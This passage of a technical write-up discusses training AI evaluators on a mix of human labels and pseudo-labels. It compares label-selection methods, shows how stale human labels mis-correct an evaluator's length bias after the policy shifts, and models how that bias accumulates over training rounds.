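| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, random choice | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, most divided votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, largest distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference when majority votes labeled the other four fifths. The methods that mixed these labels did better when they trained on the true labels alone. CARE beat even the selection that used the true distances, so part of its advantage comes from discarding doubtful pseudo-labels.

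These labels are exact answers, not preferences, but the result for divided votes is relevant to preference data. An evaluator with a systematic error can be confident about the pairs it gets wrong, so a developer who buys labels only for pairs the evaluator is unsure about will miss many of these errors.

When some pairs are more likely than others to receive a human label, a developer can't use those labels to estimate the evaluator's average error without reweighting them. If a pair was four times as likely to be selected, its label should count a quarter as much in the average. Reweighting works only if every pair has some chance of selection, so a developer who always labels the highest-ranked pairs needs a separate random sample to measure the error.

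### When the policy has moved on

Prediction-powered inference and ABC-Align both assume that the human-labeled pairs come from the same distribution as the pseudo-labeled pairs. This holds at the start of a training run if the developer picks pairs at random for human labeling. It fails once the policy produces different answers and the human labels are still for the old ones.

In the quality-and-length example, the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, both before and after the policy's shift. Before the shift, the evaluator picks the longer answer 64.8 percent of the time, so the correction from human labels is 14.8 points. After the shift, it picks the longer answer 85.2 percent of the time. Subtracting the old correction gives 70.4 percent, but the true figure is still 50. More human labels on the old pairs would narrow the confidence interval without removing this 20.4-point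 error.

New human labels on 100 of the current policy's pairs would quickly reveal the problem. They would show that the evaluator overrates longer answers by about 35 points, with a standard error of about 5, while the old correction predicts 15. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the labels would cost $130.

Reweighting the old labels costs even less. A developer could give more weight to old pairs that differ greatly in length, to match the current mix of pairs. This works only if the developer knows which features have changed and some of the old pairs resemble the new ones.

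ABC-Align's experiments don't test stale human labels. In the reward model and DPO experiments, the trusted and pseudo-labeled pairs came from random splits of the same dataset. In the GRPO experiment, the policy changed, but the automatic check scored its current answers at every step. People could not score essays or advice that quickly.

### Keeping human labels across rounds

A developer who trains in rounds also has to decide whether to keep the original human data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied models trained on the output of earlier models. Quality declined from round to round when they replaced the previous data with each round's output, but remained stable when they added the new output to the original data and all earlier output.

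For linear regression, the error provably grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replaces the earlier data, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulates. With accumulation, round i supplies only 1/i of the data up to that point, so its noise adds 1/i² to the variance, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6.

This proof covers random noise, which partly cancels when data accumulates. Systematic errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose each evaluator learns the average bias of its training labels, then adds 1 more unit of bias in the same direction when it labels the next batch. The table shows the evaluator's bias, assuming unbiased human labels and equal batch sizes.

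| Training data in each round | Bias after 10 rounds | Bias after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest pseudo-labels only | 10 | 100 |
| Human labels and all pseudo-labels so far | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| One tenth human labels, the rest newest pseudo-labels | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Half human labels, half newest pseudo-labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Accumulation greatly slows the growth of error but never stops it, because human labels become a shrinking share of the data. If human labels stay at a fixed share h, the error levels off at (1 − h)/h units. Also in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a related result for regression, in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows.

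Developers can keep the share of human labels fixed without buying more by repeating or upweighting the ones they have. Arazo and colleagues did this by putting a minimum number of truly labeled images in every batch. For preference data, though, old comparisons can't fully replace new ones. If the first policy never invented a citation, comparisons of its answers can't show how people judge answers with invented citations.
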